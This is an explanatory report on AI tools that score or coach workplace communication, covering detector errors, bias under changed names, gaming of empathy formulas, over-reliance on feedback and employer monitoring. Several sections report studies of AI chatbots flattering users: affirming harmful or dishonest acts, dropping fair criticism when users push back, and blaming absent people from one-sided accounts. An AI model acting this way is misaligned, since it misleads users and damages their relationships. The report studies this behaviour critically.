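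If 50 of 1,000 remarks are dismissive, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a detector works. A detector that caught 45 of the 50 dismissive remarks could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 harmless ones, or one in 190, for 90% of its flags to be correct.

The errors also make people look more alike than they are. Someone who is never dismissive would get about 10 flags per 100 remarks, while someone who is dismissive in 5% of their remarks would get about 14. A manager who saw only the totals would have trouble telling them apart.

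In a trial that relied on this detector, the same errors can make a real improvement look much smaller than it is. If feedback halved the share of dismissive remarks from 5% to 2.5%, the share flagged would fall only from 14% to 12%, provided the detector made the same kinds of errors in both groups.

Flags are more useful for deciding what a person should review. In the example, a reviewer who checked the 140 flagged remarks would find 45 of the 50 dismissive ones without reading the other 860. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes a real case from New York. With help from language models, reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented police stops by watching a quarter of the usual footage. But reviewers who relied on the software alone to choose the footage could miss almost half of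 those stops.

### Scores that change with a name

Random errors partly cancel out over many conversations, but errors linked to a person's name or dialect do not. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) took 3,000 real call-center transcripts and changed details that should not affect how an agent is judged. They then had 18 language models answer yes-or-no questions about each agent, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern.

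Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the answers changed, depending on the model. Switching the agent's apparent gender changed 6.8% of answers on average, and using a name associated with another ethnicity changed 6.0%. Combining the name with cues such as a few Spanish words changed 9.7%.

These figures show inconsistency, but they don't show which group the models disadvantage. The measure counts changes in either direction, so a model could favor "Priya" as often as "Michael". Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had run the same transcript twice.

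Information about an agent's past performance affected the models' judgments most, changing up to 16.4% of answers. For example, a model given last month's note that an agent "needs more empathy" may repeat the criticism after the agent has improved. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly. Employers could remove names and old notes before scoring, but removing a dialect would require rewriting what the person said.

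### Raising a score without treating anyone better

Genesys publishes the formula for its empathy score, which makes it easy to see how an agent could raise it:

Score = 100 × (empathetic phrases − unhelpful phrases) / (empathetic phrases + unhelpful phrases)

An agent who uses two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones scores −20. If she adds five stock phrases such as "I appreciate your patience," the software counts seven empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones, and her score rises to 100 × (7 − 3) / (7 + 3), or +40. The customer still hears all three unhelpful remarks, and the call takes longer. An agent who says "I'm glad to hear that" once, and nothing the software considers unhelpful, scores 100, the maximum.

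Genesys lists "Sorry that we couldn't help you" as part of an empathetic response and "There is nothing we can do" as unhelpful. The first is kinder and deserves a higher score, but the customer gets no help either way. An employer who saw scores rise might wrongly assume that agents were solving more problems.

Call centers were scripting empathy before language models began scoring it. Fortune (2016) quoted a script in which the agent thanks a customer for five years of business, apologizes, and describes loving television before confirming that her cable isn't working. Software that counts warm phrases would probably rate the script highly.

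No study seems to have documented staff raising an AI empathy score while treating customers no better. The closest case is the police officers who deliberately met their software's criteria, but they may have treated people better as a result. Some evidence suggests that scores can be manipulated this way. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues varied the strength of agents' sympathy, for example by replacing "I understand" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that," 7.9% of the models' answers changed on average, even though the agents solved the same problems. The researchers don't report how often the stronger wording helped the agent.

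As with the support agents' dashboard, an employer can check for this by comparing the scores with customer surveys or with how often customers call back about the same problem.

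## Do people defer too much to these judgments?

In experiments, people have changed their view of a face, a conflict or their own feelings to match an AI's judgment, even when researchers had rigged it. At work, many people have argued with AI feedback on their conduct or never looked at it. No workplace study seems to have tested whether staff follow wrong feedback as readily as right, so it isn't clear whether employers should worry more about too much deference or too little.

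### Following feedback is not always a mistake

Suppose a support agent thinks she interrupted a customer twice, and the software reports ten interruptions. She changes her estimate to six, which closes half of the gap. Researchers call this share the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5

The weight of advice is 0.5 whether she trusted the software too little (under-reliance) or too much (over-reliance). She trusted it too little if she really interrupted ten times, and too much if she interrupted only twice and the software counted every "mm-hm" as an interruption. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar point about another common measure, how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's.

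To measure over-reliance, researchers have to compare how people respond to right and wrong feedback. The table shows three imaginary groups of agents.

| Group | Accept correct comments | Accept wrong comments |
|---|---|---|
| Good judges of the feedback | 80% | 20% |
| Over-reliant | 80% | 75% |
| Under-reliant | 25% | 20% |

Researchers need to give agents both correct and wrong comments to distinguish good judges from agents who rely on the comments too much or too little. Good judges and over-reliant agents would both accept correct comments, while good judges and under-reliant agents would both reject wrong ones.

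### An experiment with false feedback

Researchers could take one recorded call from each of 300 agents and have trained reviewers note what happened in it. Each agent would answer questions about her call, such as whether she let the customer finish explaining the problem. The software would then give her six comments in the same format, three true and three deliberately false.

She would answer the same questions again to show whether her beliefs had changed. Reviewers who didn't know which comments she had read would then score her next 20 calls to show whether her behavior had changed. Researchers need both measures because an agent may privately reject a comment and follow it anyway. Telling some agents that the comments came from a supervisor would show whether people defer to AI in particular or to anyone who assesses them. The agents' real supervisors should never see the false comments,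 and the researchers would have to tell agents the truth soon afterward.

In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received a similar mix of AI writing suggestions about their proposals, four sound and four flawed. The main comparison, with 129 students, tested whether having to justify each decision in writing made them more careful.

This design works only where there is a correct answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out that over-reliance is harder to define for subjective personal questions than for coding or factual ones. Nobody can look up whether an apology was warm enough, but researchers can give two groups opposite judgments of the same behavior. If both groups come to believe what they read, at least one has accepted a wrong judgment.

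### Right and wrong advice can be equally persuasive

The study closest to this design, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), tested general reasoning. People answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When they didn't learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two AIs as equally persuasive.

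The second result is worrying for feedback at work, because staff rarely find out whether a comment on their tone was right. But the researchers chose questions that people find difficult. In a trial run, people choosing between two options were right only 47% of the time, so they had little reason to trust their first answers. An agent who remembers the call has more information for judging the feedback.

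### False readings of emotion

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) showed 64 people readings from a skin sensor. The system described the readings to one group as a sign of being "stressed" and to another as a sign of being "alert and engaged", while a third group got no interpretation. People's reports of their own emotions shifted to match the description they got. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system knew something about their emotions that they didn't. Skin conductance rises with both stress and excitement, so neither description was plainly false, but people had no good reason to prefer the one they were given.

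People can also explain away a system's mistakes. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, in *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), gave 12 people a meter that supposedly measured the emotion in their writing but moved at random. Many of them tested it as they wrote, yet they still found it slightly accurate. They tended to disregard contrary evidence, such as the meter falling when they wrote something happy.

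The closest experiment to a test of false feedback on people's own social behavior gave them false feedback on someone else's. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022) had Japanese students rate a person in a 30-second video, then watch it again beside an emotion score that the researchers had rigged but attributed to an unbiased AI. Students who saw a favorable score rated an angry politician and a cheerful runner more positively than students who saw an unfavorable one. In a third test, 17 students rated a job interviewer more positively after seeing a favorable score than before.

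These results are suggestive but weak. Ratings of the politician did not change significantly from the first viewing to the second, and the interviewer test had no comparison group. The statistics also seem to treat each student's six answers as if they came from six different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Students who had just seen a score of 95 may also have echoed the number without changing their minds.

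Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a more careful test in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They then saw another answer and could change their own. When the other answer differed from theirs, they switched 32.7% of the time if it came from an AI and 11.3% of the time if it came from a person.

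The label explains most of this difference. People switched 31.8% of the time when the researchers labeled another person's answers as an AI's, but 16.8% of the time when they labeled the AI's answers as a person's. The label had the opposite effect on the debt collectors, who were being judged themselves.

Even switching a third of the time may not have been over-reliance. The AI was right about 66% of the time, compared with about 63% for the people whose answers it had learned from. There were only two possible answers, so one side had to be right in every disagreement, and at those accuracy rates it would be the AI slightly more often.

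The harm came from people learning the AI's bias toward "sad". Over time they gave that answer more often themselves, before they had seen the AI's answer. They called about half the groups sad at the start, which was the correct share, but 61% by the last block of trials. In a separate task, judging which way dots were moving, a biased algorithm influenced people as much as an accurate one did, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

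### Most people say they follow an AI's personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people act on an AI's advice about their own lives. The study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), used a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship issue with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests with it.

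Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. The gap is only 16 percentage points, so much of the 75.6% may reflect a general willingness to try a chatbot's suggestions, or to tell researchers so.

Discussing a personal issue left people feeling slightly worse than discussing hobbies did, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who hadn't, but this was just as true in the control group. Those who followed the advice may simply have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

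None of this shows over-reliance, because the trial contained almost no bad advice. The researchers judged 0.09% of the AI's messages potentially harmful, and a filter blocked those. Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that more than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. Following it would be a mistake if it was less reliable than the other advice, but the trial did not measure how good each suggestion was.

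People may also become more willing to follow an AI's advice as they use it more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days, and participants reported following its advice more as the week went on. The researchers also tested over-reliance more directly, by having an AI suggest impossible uses for a household object and counting how many each person accepted. People whose AI had personal information about them accepted no more than the rest. But every group had used an AI all week, so the test can't show whether the conversations had made people less critical.

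### Changing one's mind about a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either took their side or did not. Those whose AI took their side were less willing to repair the relationship.

This comes closer to over-reliance than the advice trial does. The researchers had instructed the flattering AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable, so its agreement contained no information about who was right. But the other group also talked to an AI, which may have made them more willing to apologize, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from each AI.

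Warning people doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering AI about a conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust in the AI by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the wording and the kind of trust, but did not significantly change people's belief that they had been in the right.

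However, the data don't fully support the title. With the strongest warning, the belief fell by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, and the margin of error includes a fall of 0.20. The warning may have reduced the AI's influence about as much as it reduced trust.

People also change their minds when an AI argues against them. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading an AI's counterarguments. The study did not test whether the same arguments would have had the same effect coming from a person, and changing one's mind because of a good argument is not over-reliance.

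### Reluctance to trust machines on subjective questions

Earlier research found the opposite problem, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online lab studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. In their summary, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they explain that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion.

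From this evidence, we would expect people to doubt a machine's opinion of their empathy. But Castelo and colleagues also found that people were less reluctant when the task seemed more objective, or when the algorithm seemed more human in how it handled emotion. An empathy score out of 100 may make the judgment seem more objective, and a chatbot that writes sympathetically may seem more human.

Tests with newer AI have found less aversion. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice, even when the AI advice was labeled as such. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to rate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no general preference for human answers.

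But people who rate an AI highly won't necessarily do what it suggests. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI first, some with another person and some with nobody. People rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but the average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount (£25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice).

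This is good evidence that people can like an advisor without following its advice, but weaker evidence that people resist AI, because the AI gave them little new advice to defer to. It affirmed what people were already planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36.

The workplace studies give stronger evidence of resistance. Meeting hosts explained away charts of who was talking, many support agents left their dashboards unopened, and debt collectors did worse when they knew an AI was assessing them. Trainee counselors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) were more selective. They used AI feedback to check whether they were coming across as they intended, but rejected comments that didn't fit the conversation or contradicted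 an earlier comment. This was good judgment, but it shows only that they caught the obvious errors.

### Why people defer in some cases and not others

Flattery is part of the explanation. Jones and colleagues found that it was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and in the UK trial, people followed advice more often when the AI had flattered them. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from an exploratory analysis. A lack of flattery would also help explain why the meeting hosts resisted the critical feedback they received.

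But people also accept unflattering judgments. Participants in the skin-sensor study adopted the label "stressed" as well as the more pleasant one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among three AI advisors for everyday dilemmas. They most often chose the advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of their preferred decision (40% of choices, compared with about 32% for the advisor that matched both). The researchers inferred these preferences from a questionnaire about values, though, so some people may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation.

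Whether people asked for the feedback could also affect how they respond to it. Participants in the UK trial had signed up for a conversation and chosen its subject, while the meeting hosts got criticism in the middle of a task. The two groups also differed in what they heard and in how researchers measured their response, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of asking. Many of the managers who volunteered for coaching hardly used their chatbot, so asking for feedback doesn't guarantee that people will engage with it.

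People may rely on AI less or more when their boss is watching. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI because they expected a human resources manager to mark them down for it. When workers played the manager's role, they did penalize others for relying on AI. But if the boss can see the AI's score, an employee has a reason to follow the feedback even if she thinks it is wrong. A customer service agent may apologize three times to keep her empathy gauge green without believing that the customer wants an apology. She would be over-relying on the AI in her conduct but not in her beliefs, so a survey of how much she trusts the software would not detect it.

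No study seems to have isolated the effect of how confident social feedback sounds. In the most relevant result, Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than a one-line hint such as "The correct answer is: A". The hint was unhedged, so confidence alone can't explain the AI's influence. People may respond more to reasons, in which case a chatbot that explains its judgment could mislead them more easily than a score on a dashboard.

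These results best fit the idea that people defer when they have little evidence of their own. They deferred about faces they had seen for half a second and physics questions they could barely answer, but resisted feedback on meetings they had just attended and conversations they could reread. If so, people should be most likely to rely too much on feedback about things they can't observe in themselves, such as how their voice sounded to someone else, and these things are also hard for software to judge. No experiment has tested this prediction with feedback at work.

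### How an employer could measure it

Surveys alone would not be enough to measure over-reliance at work. Participants in the moving-dots task misjudged which algorithm had influenced them, and *LLMs as Oracles* found that people underestimate how often they ask AI to make personal judgments for them. The main workplace trials measured changes in speech, sales or collections, but did not separate the effects of correct AI comments from those of mistaken ones.

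An employer could do this without deceiving anyone, because the software already makes mistakes. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 comments telling agents to explain the next step to customers, and find that 150 were wrong because the agent had already done so. The employer could then measure how much longer agents' explanations became over the following week. If they grew by 20% after correct comments and by 18% after wrong ones, agents would seem to be following the software whether or not it was right. If they grew by only 2% after wrong comments, agents would seem to be good at telling when the software was wrong.

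Agents who already explain things well differ from those who don't, so each group should have its own comparison group of similar agents who received no comment that week. The employer could create these comparison groups by withholding a random tenth of all comments, whether right or wrong.

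## What does this feedback do to relationships at work?

No study seems to have tracked how well two colleagues get on before and after one of them receives AI feedback. Claims that such feedback helps or harms working relationships therefore rest on evidence from other settings, mostly private conversations with chatbots. It shows that people are less willing to repair a conflict after a chatbot takes their side than after one criticizes them. It also gives some reason to hope that an AI that will disagree with users could help.

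### When an AI hears only one side

Suppose a manager tells a coaching chatbot that a colleague undermined her in a meeting. If the chatbot, which wasn't there, replies that her anger is justified, she may feel better and put off a conversation that she and the colleague need to have.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, reports that 11 AI models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. Cheng and colleagues tested the models on thousands of descriptions of things people had done or were considering.

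That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. On 3,027 general advice questions, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the gap was 48 points. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge disputes, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The rate for people was 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had found to be in the wrong.

The models also affirmed 47% of a third set of statements, which described harmful or dishonest acts. In some of these, people considered acts that could happen in any office, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier or putting a former supervisor's signature on some work.

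Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined being at fault in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or a critical chatbot. The table shows how supportive responses changed people's answers compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

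| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own past conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. These results still reflect only what people said they intended to do. The closest measure of behavior was a message people wrote to the other person in the dilemma. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

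People still preferred flattering replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more, and said they were more likely to use it again. A warm tone didn't change how they judged the conflict. Neither did whether the reply was labeled as AI-written, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

### Did flattery do the harm, or did criticism do some good?

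Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the harm done by flattery from any good done by criticism. This matters to employers because if criticism accounted for much of the measured effect, an AI that disagrees could help people make up.

A later result weakly suggests that Cheng's critical replies did people good. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those with the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, and they were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. The evidence is weak because blame is not the same as willingness to apologize. A trial with flattering, neutral and critical chatbots, plus a group with no chatbot, could show whether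 critical replies help.

Repeated flattery may do a different kind of harm. In the main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people were either in a group without AI or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. People who talked to the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

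The researchers think satisfaction dropped because effortless understanding makes human company seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13. The drop in satisfaction was small and the outcome was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone applies it to colleagues.

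Science also published a letter challenging Cheng's study, along with a reply. In the letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that flattering replies changed what people intended to do but questions the method. According to extracts in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng doubts that highly rated online comments show how people respond to someone they know, since people flatter one another too. Meng also warns that a less flattering AI may seem less empathetic, so fewer people would use it.

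In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues defend comparing AI with strangers who have no stake in the conflict, arguing that many people treat AI as a neutral outsider. They got similar results with a different group of online raters. But they concede that no single human comparison is ideal, and that friends might differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

A colleague who hears the manager's story may flatter her to stay on good terms, or may tell her the truth because they have to work with both people. Nobody has measured which is more common, so we can't assume that "49% more than people" also means 49% more than colleagues. But Meng's objection doesn't affect the three experiments, because they compare one AI reply with another.

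### What carries over to workplace tools

The finding applies most directly to coaching chatbots that get only one person's account of a quarrel. It applies much less to software that analyzes a recording, since the recording at least includes the other person's words. It hardly applies to a call-center gauge or a chart of speaking time, where the usual problem is unwelcome criticism.

Chatbots also seem to flatter people less about work than about their personal lives. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 real conflicts, half of them from work. AI raters scored the replies to work conflicts as less sycophantic than the replies to personal ones (p = 0.023). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic model, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most, so the vendor's choice of model could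 affect the advice a manager gets.

Yu and Rau also had about 1,000 people rate prepared replies. Trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the AI gushed, especially about work. Cheng found that people trust a flatterer more, but that study tested a different kind of flattery. Yu and Rau's most sycophantic replies glorified the user. The models in Cheng's study tended to sound detached, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. When someone admitted pretending to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model called this "unconventional" and credited them with a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

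People may therefore recognize obvious flattery but miss approval that sounds like analysis. This is a concern for workplace tools, which often present their judgments as data. In one of Cheng's experiments, people who thought the adviser was more objective were also more influenced by flattery. This is a correlation, and nobody has tested it with a workplace coach.

Vendors can reduce sycophancy in their models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance in a stress test built from conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic used its own model to grade the responses, and it cannot say how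 much of the improvement came from the training it designed to reduce sycophancy.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which the user didn't. A manager who disputes a fair criticism might therefore persuade a chatbot coach to withdraw it. A human coach can give way too, but one who has also spoken to the manager's team has more reason to stand by the criticism.

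### Do colleagues stop talking to each other?

An AI might also affect relationships by replacing a conversation with the other person. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or a neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (by 0.18). The researchers did not check whether participants went on to have the conversation.

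The evidence from workplaces is about AI assistance with tasks. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI. They were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when they imagined using AI, particularly for brainstorming. The drop was smaller when colleagues could see the AI being used in a shared workspace. Managers' relationships seemed less vulnerable than those of other staff.

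Someone who asks software how they came across may likewise be less inclined to ask a colleague who was in the room. This is a reasonable guess, but asking for an opinion of oneself is different from asking for help with a task. Many people find it so awkward that they would never have asked anyone, so for them the software isn't replacing a conversation with a colleague.

People Matters reports that nearly a third of workers in a study by The Adaptavist Group, a technology company, said they now interact less with colleagues because of AI. The figure doesn't show which conversations they lost. Losing quick questions about the holiday policy may matter little, and fewer interruptions could even improve relations with whoever used to answer them.

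Kelly Monahan, a workplace consultant quoted in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025), worries about losing colleagues who challenge our ideas. The article also gives the opposing view that a chatbot can supplement human conversation. Chow and colleagues cite research that supports both views. It found that people who often used AI at work were lonelier, but that AI use also increased their need for company, which led them to help colleagues more.

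Tools that carry messages between colleagues raise this question most directly. Suppose staff in a department raise 10 complaints a month in person and keep another 30 to themselves. The employer introduces a chatbot like Emily, and a month later it passes on 20 complaints while staff raise 7 in person. People now hear 27 complaints instead of 10, but colleagues have three fewer conversations about them.

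Whether that is an improvement depends on the complaint. A junior analyst who would never tell a partner that he interrupts her gains a great deal. Two equals who used to settle problems by talking may lose something, because neither can explain, apologize or ask what the other meant. No study has counted direct conversations before and after one of these tools was introduced. The consulting firm's staff, several of whom wanted to criticize colleagues in person, showed little sign of using a chatbot to do it instead.

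### When the AI writes the message

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines what happens when people let an AI speak for them. For the study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to analyze 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs about a situation, making value judgments that aren't one's own, or acting against one's values.

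Users most often risked acting against their values through complete scripting, where Claude wrote a ready-to-use message or plan and the user seemed to adopt it unchanged. Some users asked what to say at every step. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers.

The researchers summarized about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted sending them, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me." Some of the messages led to arguments or got the sender blocked. The recipients were romantic interests, family members and former partners, so these cases are not direct evidence about colleagues.

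Such outcomes were rare. Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot. The figure also includes the roughly 40% of conversations that were about software, so the rate among people who asked for help with a personal message must be higher. The study can't show how many AI-written messages went well, because someone whose apology worked has even less reason to report back.

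Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude judged people it knew only from the user's account. In severe cases, including some workplace conflicts, it described people as "gaslighting" or "abusive" and assigned blame in percentages. A manager told that an employee is 80% at fault is unlikely to start their next meeting by asking for the employee's side. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a vendor that relied on user ratings could easily miss the problem.

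These findings concern advice and assistance, and they give employers a reason to prefer tools that leave the writing to the user. A training executive at Skillsoft similarly argues in Fortune (2026) that people won't develop emotional skills if AI handles difficult conversations for them, but can build those skills by rehearsing with an AI and getting feedback. Skillsoft sells such a tool, but the trial of practice chats with an AI coach supports part of her argument.

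The most hopeful evidence comes from cases in which an AI prompted someone to think about the other person, as Emily did with the senior consultant whose explanations had assumed too much. In Cheng's study, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A coach could instead be designed to ask how the colleague would describe the same meeting. The chatbot can ask this without determining who was right, and including the question costs the vendor nothing.

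### Will everyone sound the same?

If a few companies supply the software that scores communication, their idea of good communication could spread to thousands of workplaces. The software might mark an engineer's sentence "This will fail under load" as too harsh. If she changes it to "I wonder if we should think about load," a colleague could miss the warning.

The best evidence that AI makes people write alike also comes from research on AI writing assistance rather than feedback. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about cultural topics with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions pushed Indian participants toward Western writing styles. The experiment did not test whether they kept writing that way afterward.

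Feedback may have a weaker effect because people still have to find their own words, as they mostly did in the trial of practice chats. The coached participants did become more alike in what they tried to do, such as asking questions and holding back advice, but that was the purpose of the coaching.

The greater risk may come from scoring systems that reward particular phrases. If every agent says "I appreciate your patience" to raise their score, customers will soon stop taking it as sincere. A communication specialist quoted by the trade publication VKTR similarly argues that a personal note creates distance if it could have gone to anyone. This is plausible, but no study seems to have measured whether staff at companies with these tools grow more alike over time.

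A single empathy score can't capture what workers value in a co-worker, because they don't agree on one ideal. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534. They identified 75 qualities that people value in a co-worker, and found disagreement about whether an AI should show warmth.

Shared norms can also help relationships. Workplaces have unwritten rules about how to disagree with a boss or chase a late reply, and newcomers often learn them by breaking them. Software that explains the rules privately could spare a new employee some embarrassment. It would help most if the team chose the rules and could change them, because a vendor's defaults may not suit that team.

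### When the manager can see the score

An employee who privately receives a report that they interrupted a colleague four times can use it to do better. If the same report goes to their manager, it could become evidence in a pay review, so the employee has a reason to hide mistakes, dispute the count or avoid difficult conversations on recorded calls.

Research on workplace monitoring gives employers reason for caution. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found that it was associated with more stress. Workers had more positive attitudes where the monitoring was open and less intrusive. Most of this research concerns older systems that track activity such as keystrokes and call times, and monitoring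 without useful advice may do less good than AI feedback.

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested whether people respond differently to monitoring by an algorithm than by a human. In two experiments, people came up with ideas while being monitored, and those who believed the monitor was an algorithm performed worse than those who believed it was a human. In another, 814 people imagined working in a call center. Those monitored by an algorithm felt they had less autonomy and were more inclined to resist, but less so if the stated purpose was to help them develop.

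That last result supports the idea that the same software can help or harm depending on how an employer uses it, but the participants only imagined the job. Real employees will judge the stated purpose by what their employer does with the scores. A single warning letter based on a "developmental" score could make them trust the employer's assurances much less.

The trials of feedback are consistent with this but do not prove it. The online instructors improved with private feedback, while the debt collectors did worse when they knew that an AI was assessing them. These studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a manager's access. An employer could test that effect directly by giving everyone the same report, letting managers in half of the teams see it, and asking staff a few months later how much they trust their manager.

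Access to the data can also protect staff. Agents at the European financial firm liked being able to check a trainer's opinion against all of their calls. An employee whose boss calls her abrupt after overhearing one bad conversation could show that the other 200 were fine, but only if she can see the data and play back the recordings. That access gives her some of the power that the software would otherwise give her boss.

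### Europe's ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly in its guidelines, which don't bind the courts. General monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify as medical or safety use. A call center may not use voice analysis to track whether its agents are angry, although this ban doesn't cover tracking customers' anger. The guidelines allow emotion recognition in personal training, provided that the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the person's assessment or promotion. This is much the same distinction between development and evaluation that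 Schlund and Zitek tested.

The guidelines apply the ban only to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that infers from an email's wording that its writer is angry. It also doesn't cover software that detects that someone smiled or raised their voice without concluding that they are happy or angry.

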